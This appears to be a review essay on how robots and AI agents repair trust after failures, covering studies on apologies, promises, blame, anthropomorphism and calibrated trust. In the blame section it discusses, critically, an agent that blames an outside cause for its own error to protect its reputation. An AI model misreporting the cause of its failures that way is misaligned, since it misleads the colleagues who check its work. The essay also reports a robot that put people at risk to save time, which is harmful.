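Esterwood and Robert (2023) found in *Three Strikes and you are out!* that after a robot failed repeatedly, apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore its perceived trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored its perceived benevolence about equally well. Denials did worst on every measure. Robert says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) that the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out". The same article reports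 that the experiment had 240 participants.

These judgements look fairly well calibrated. The earlier formula gives a robot that gets seven of ten boxes right an estimated 8/12 (0.67) chance of getting the next one right, compared with 11/12 (0.92) for a robot that gets all ten right. Participants who rated the two equally able would have overtrusted the one that made mistakes. But picking up the wrong box is not evidence of ill will, so it makes sense that ratings of benevolence recovered.

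The experiment was a hard test for some of the strategies. Participants could see that the serial numbers didn't match, so they probably knew the denials were false. The explanation restated what had gone wrong but gave no cause that might help anyone predict the next mistake. Participants also rated trustworthiness only once, at the end, so a strategy could have worked after the first mistake and lost its effect by the third. In a related study that Esterwood describes, the researchers measured trust after each mistake, and repairs made a significant difference only after the second one.

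The "three strikes" rule may also depend on how quickly the mistakes came. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that a robot that keeps failing may leave no time for trust to recover. Esterwood worries that people may not give a robot the chance to do better even when it has learned from its mistakes. That would be undertrust and worth repairing, but the robot in this study never improved.

Promises are especially risky when failures recur. The warehouse robot promised to do better after each of its first two mistakes, and each time it made another. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe one study in which a promise raised trust more than a simple explanation did, and another in which trust fell further after a broken promise than when the robot had said nothing. A team might therefore let a robot promise better performance only after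 somebody has fixed the fault.

People may be less forgiving when a human-like robot breaks its word. *Do You Still Trust Me?* reports preliminary results from 164 participants who worked with either a humanoid resembling the robot Pepper or a robotic arm. Participants rated the arm's integrity highest when it made promises, but they rated the humanoid's lowest when it did the same. The humanoid scored best when it explained its mistakes. This pattern would fit the prediction that human-like machines cause deeper disappointment, but each version of the experiment had only about 20 participants, and the differences between particular versions were not statistically significant.

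### Familiar failures and robots that notice them

People may lose less trust in a robot that fails three times in the same way than in one that fails in three different ways. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people assemble six tangram puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it had the piece. Some participants saw the same failure three times, while others saw one of each kind. Trust in the robot and its perceived intelligence fell less among those who saw the same failure repeatedly.

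A robot that repeats a mistake appears not to learn, but its failures are easier to anticipate. Colleagues who know that a robot often drops small triangles can watch for that and relax about the rest. All the robots failed equally often, so the higher ratings for those that repeated a mistake were justified only to the extent that predictable failures are easier to handle.

Participants also gave higher ratings to robots that showed partial or full awareness of their failures than to one that carried on without comment, particularly after planning and gripping failures. A partially aware robot said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked for help if needed. A fully aware one identified the problem, apologised, and corrected misplaced or dropped pieces itself. Because both apologised, the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the apology. Awareness would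 be useful even without an apology, because a team can safely check a robot less often if it reliably reports its own mistakes.

### Who should take the blame

How human a machine seems may affect whether it should accept blame in an apology or place it elsewhere. *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) describes an investment experiment in which 193 participants made 40 choices over five rounds with advice from a human-like or a machine-like AI agent. The agent lost their trust and then apologised, blaming either itself or outside causes. Trust in the human-like agent recovered better when it blamed itself, while trust in the machine-like agent recovered better when it blamed outside causes.

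A possible explanation is that people expect a human-like machine to take responsibility, but expect a more machine-like one to be accurate. Admitting fault gives people a reason to doubt the machine-like one's accuracy, while blaming an outside cause does not.

Other findings on whether robots should accept blame are mixed. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises robot experiments in which apologies that accepted blame worked well across different types of failure, while denials were sometimes worse than no attempt to repair trust. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors was the most effective explanation. Part of the disagreement might come from how human the robots seemed, but it might also come from differences in the tasks and failures.

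If the aim is accurate trust, a machine should blame whatever caused the failure. If the invoice agent makes a wrong match because a supplier sent a blurred scan, saying so lets colleagues recheck other blurred scans. If the scan was clear and the agent misread it, blaming the scan would protect the agent's reputation and send its colleagues to check the wrong invoices. A designer who chose an apology's wording by how much trust it restored could easily end up with one that blames the wrong cause.

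### A house search and a hidden explosive

Experiments with simulated military robots have found little sign that human-likeness softens the effect of failure. In *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* (2024), 54 participants searched houses in virtual reality over two missions with a robot that communicated in either a more human-like or a more machine-like style. The robot made an error that cast doubt on its ability, and in some cases it then gave an explanation. Participants rated the human-like robot as more human, but neither the robot's style nor its explanation significantly affected how trust developed. The cues were subtle, and an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect.

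Kox and colleagues made a starker comparison, between a human soldier and a four-legged robot. They sent 44 students on two simulated reconnaissance missions, half following the soldier and half the robot. Both partners could detect explosives, and both were virtual characters that an experimenter secretly or openly controlled. During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. After one explosion, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the danger. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time.

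The table gives participants' average ratings of their partner on a five-point scale.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
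| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Participants largely forgave an error but not a choice that had put them at risk. Their ratings changed similarly whether the partner was a human or a robot. This is only weak evidence against both predictions about human-likeness, because the two partners may have seemed too alike to produce different reactions. On average, participants rated the human character only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

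The error explanation also began with an admission, "I failed to advise you correctly", which made it partly an apology. The choice explanation did not, so people may have been responding to the apology as well as to the difference between error and choice. Ratings might also have recovered a little without any explanation as the mission continued safely, but every partner gave one.

The repaired trust was probably inaccurate. The partner said its sensor was too weak to find explosives, which is a good reason not to follow it through a minefield, yet ratings of its ability rose. Some participants apparently blamed only the sensor and not the partner, but that distinction is little use to someone walking behind a robot that depends on the sensor. The choice explanation, by contrast, revealed that the partner put speed ahead of safety, so the lower ratings for benevolence were reasonable. A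 patrol leader who learned this could tell the robot to take safer routes in future.

### An industrial robot called Paul

Roesler (2023), in *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust*, tested forgiveness with a real robotic arm that guided 51 people through the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Written instructions introduced the robot either as a colleague named Paul or as a tool with the model name PR-5. After a first block of puzzles without errors, the robot made one mistake. It either suggested a wrong but legal move, which Roesler thought people would find understandable, or broke the game's basic rule.

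On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust fell from 85 to 64 after the mistake. Neither the robot's introduction nor the type of mistake significantly affected this fall. Participants thought Paul more transparent than PR-5, although both provided the same information. Roesler warns that this illusion could give people a wrong idea of how the robot works. Participants also viewed the robot's purpose more favourably after the legal move than after the illegal one.

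The test of forgiveness was weak because participants did not rate Paul as significantly more human-like than PR-5, or find one mistake significantly more understandable than the other. Roesler also recruited fewer people than planned. The experiment therefore shows more about the limited effect of a name than about how people respond to a robot that seems human.

Trust may also have needed repair in this case. The four-disc puzzle takes at least 15 moves, so the robot had given at least 45 correct instructions in the first block of three puzzles. One mistake after 45 successes gives an estimated reliability of 46/48, or 0.96, but participants' average rating of the robot's reliability fell from 94 to 66 out of 100. Such ratings are not exact probabilities, but a drop of this size looks like an overreaction. Showing participants the robot's full record would probably correct it better than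 giving the robot the human name Paul.

### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team that has lost trust needs to restore only enough for the task at hand, which may be less than it had before. They call this aim trust satisficing. The amount of trust needed changes during a mission, so trust may become insufficient even without a mistake. For example, a patrol that is happy to let a robot map an empty building may want more assurance before letting it work near civilians.

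Their framework lets a team raise trust, dampen it, or give a person more control so that the task requires less trust. The table applies these options to the patrol, whose robot is right 90% of the time on open ground and 60% in towns.

| Situation | Leader's estimate of the robot's accuracy | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground, after a recent mistake | 60% | Raise trust by showing the leader the robot's record there |
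| Town, after a run of successes | 90% | Dampen trust by warning that the robot often errs in towns |
| Town, with a well-informed leader | 60% | Keep trust as it is and have the human scout confirm each report |

An apology would be the wrong response in a town, because the leader already trusts the robot enough or too much. Webb and Hunt also discuss boosting trust to meet a mission's demands, but this could produce overtrust unless the team first checks that the robot can meet those demands.

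One recommendation is that teams agree in advance when control should pass between robot and human. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians should hand control to a person, while a slow rover in an empty building could operate on its own. Such rules protect people even if an apology has made them trust the drone more than they should.

During the mission, the robot would estimate its teammates' trust from their behaviour and respond when it seemed too low or too high. In an experiment with 22 participants and two robots, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But a soldier may walk out of step with a robot because the ground is rough, and a soldier who rarely intervenes may trust the robot too much. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that such measures need more research, and they outline the system but don't test it as a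 whole.

Giving a person more control also takes time and attention. If the human scout has to visit every place the robot reports on, the patrol loses much of the benefit of sending a robot ahead.
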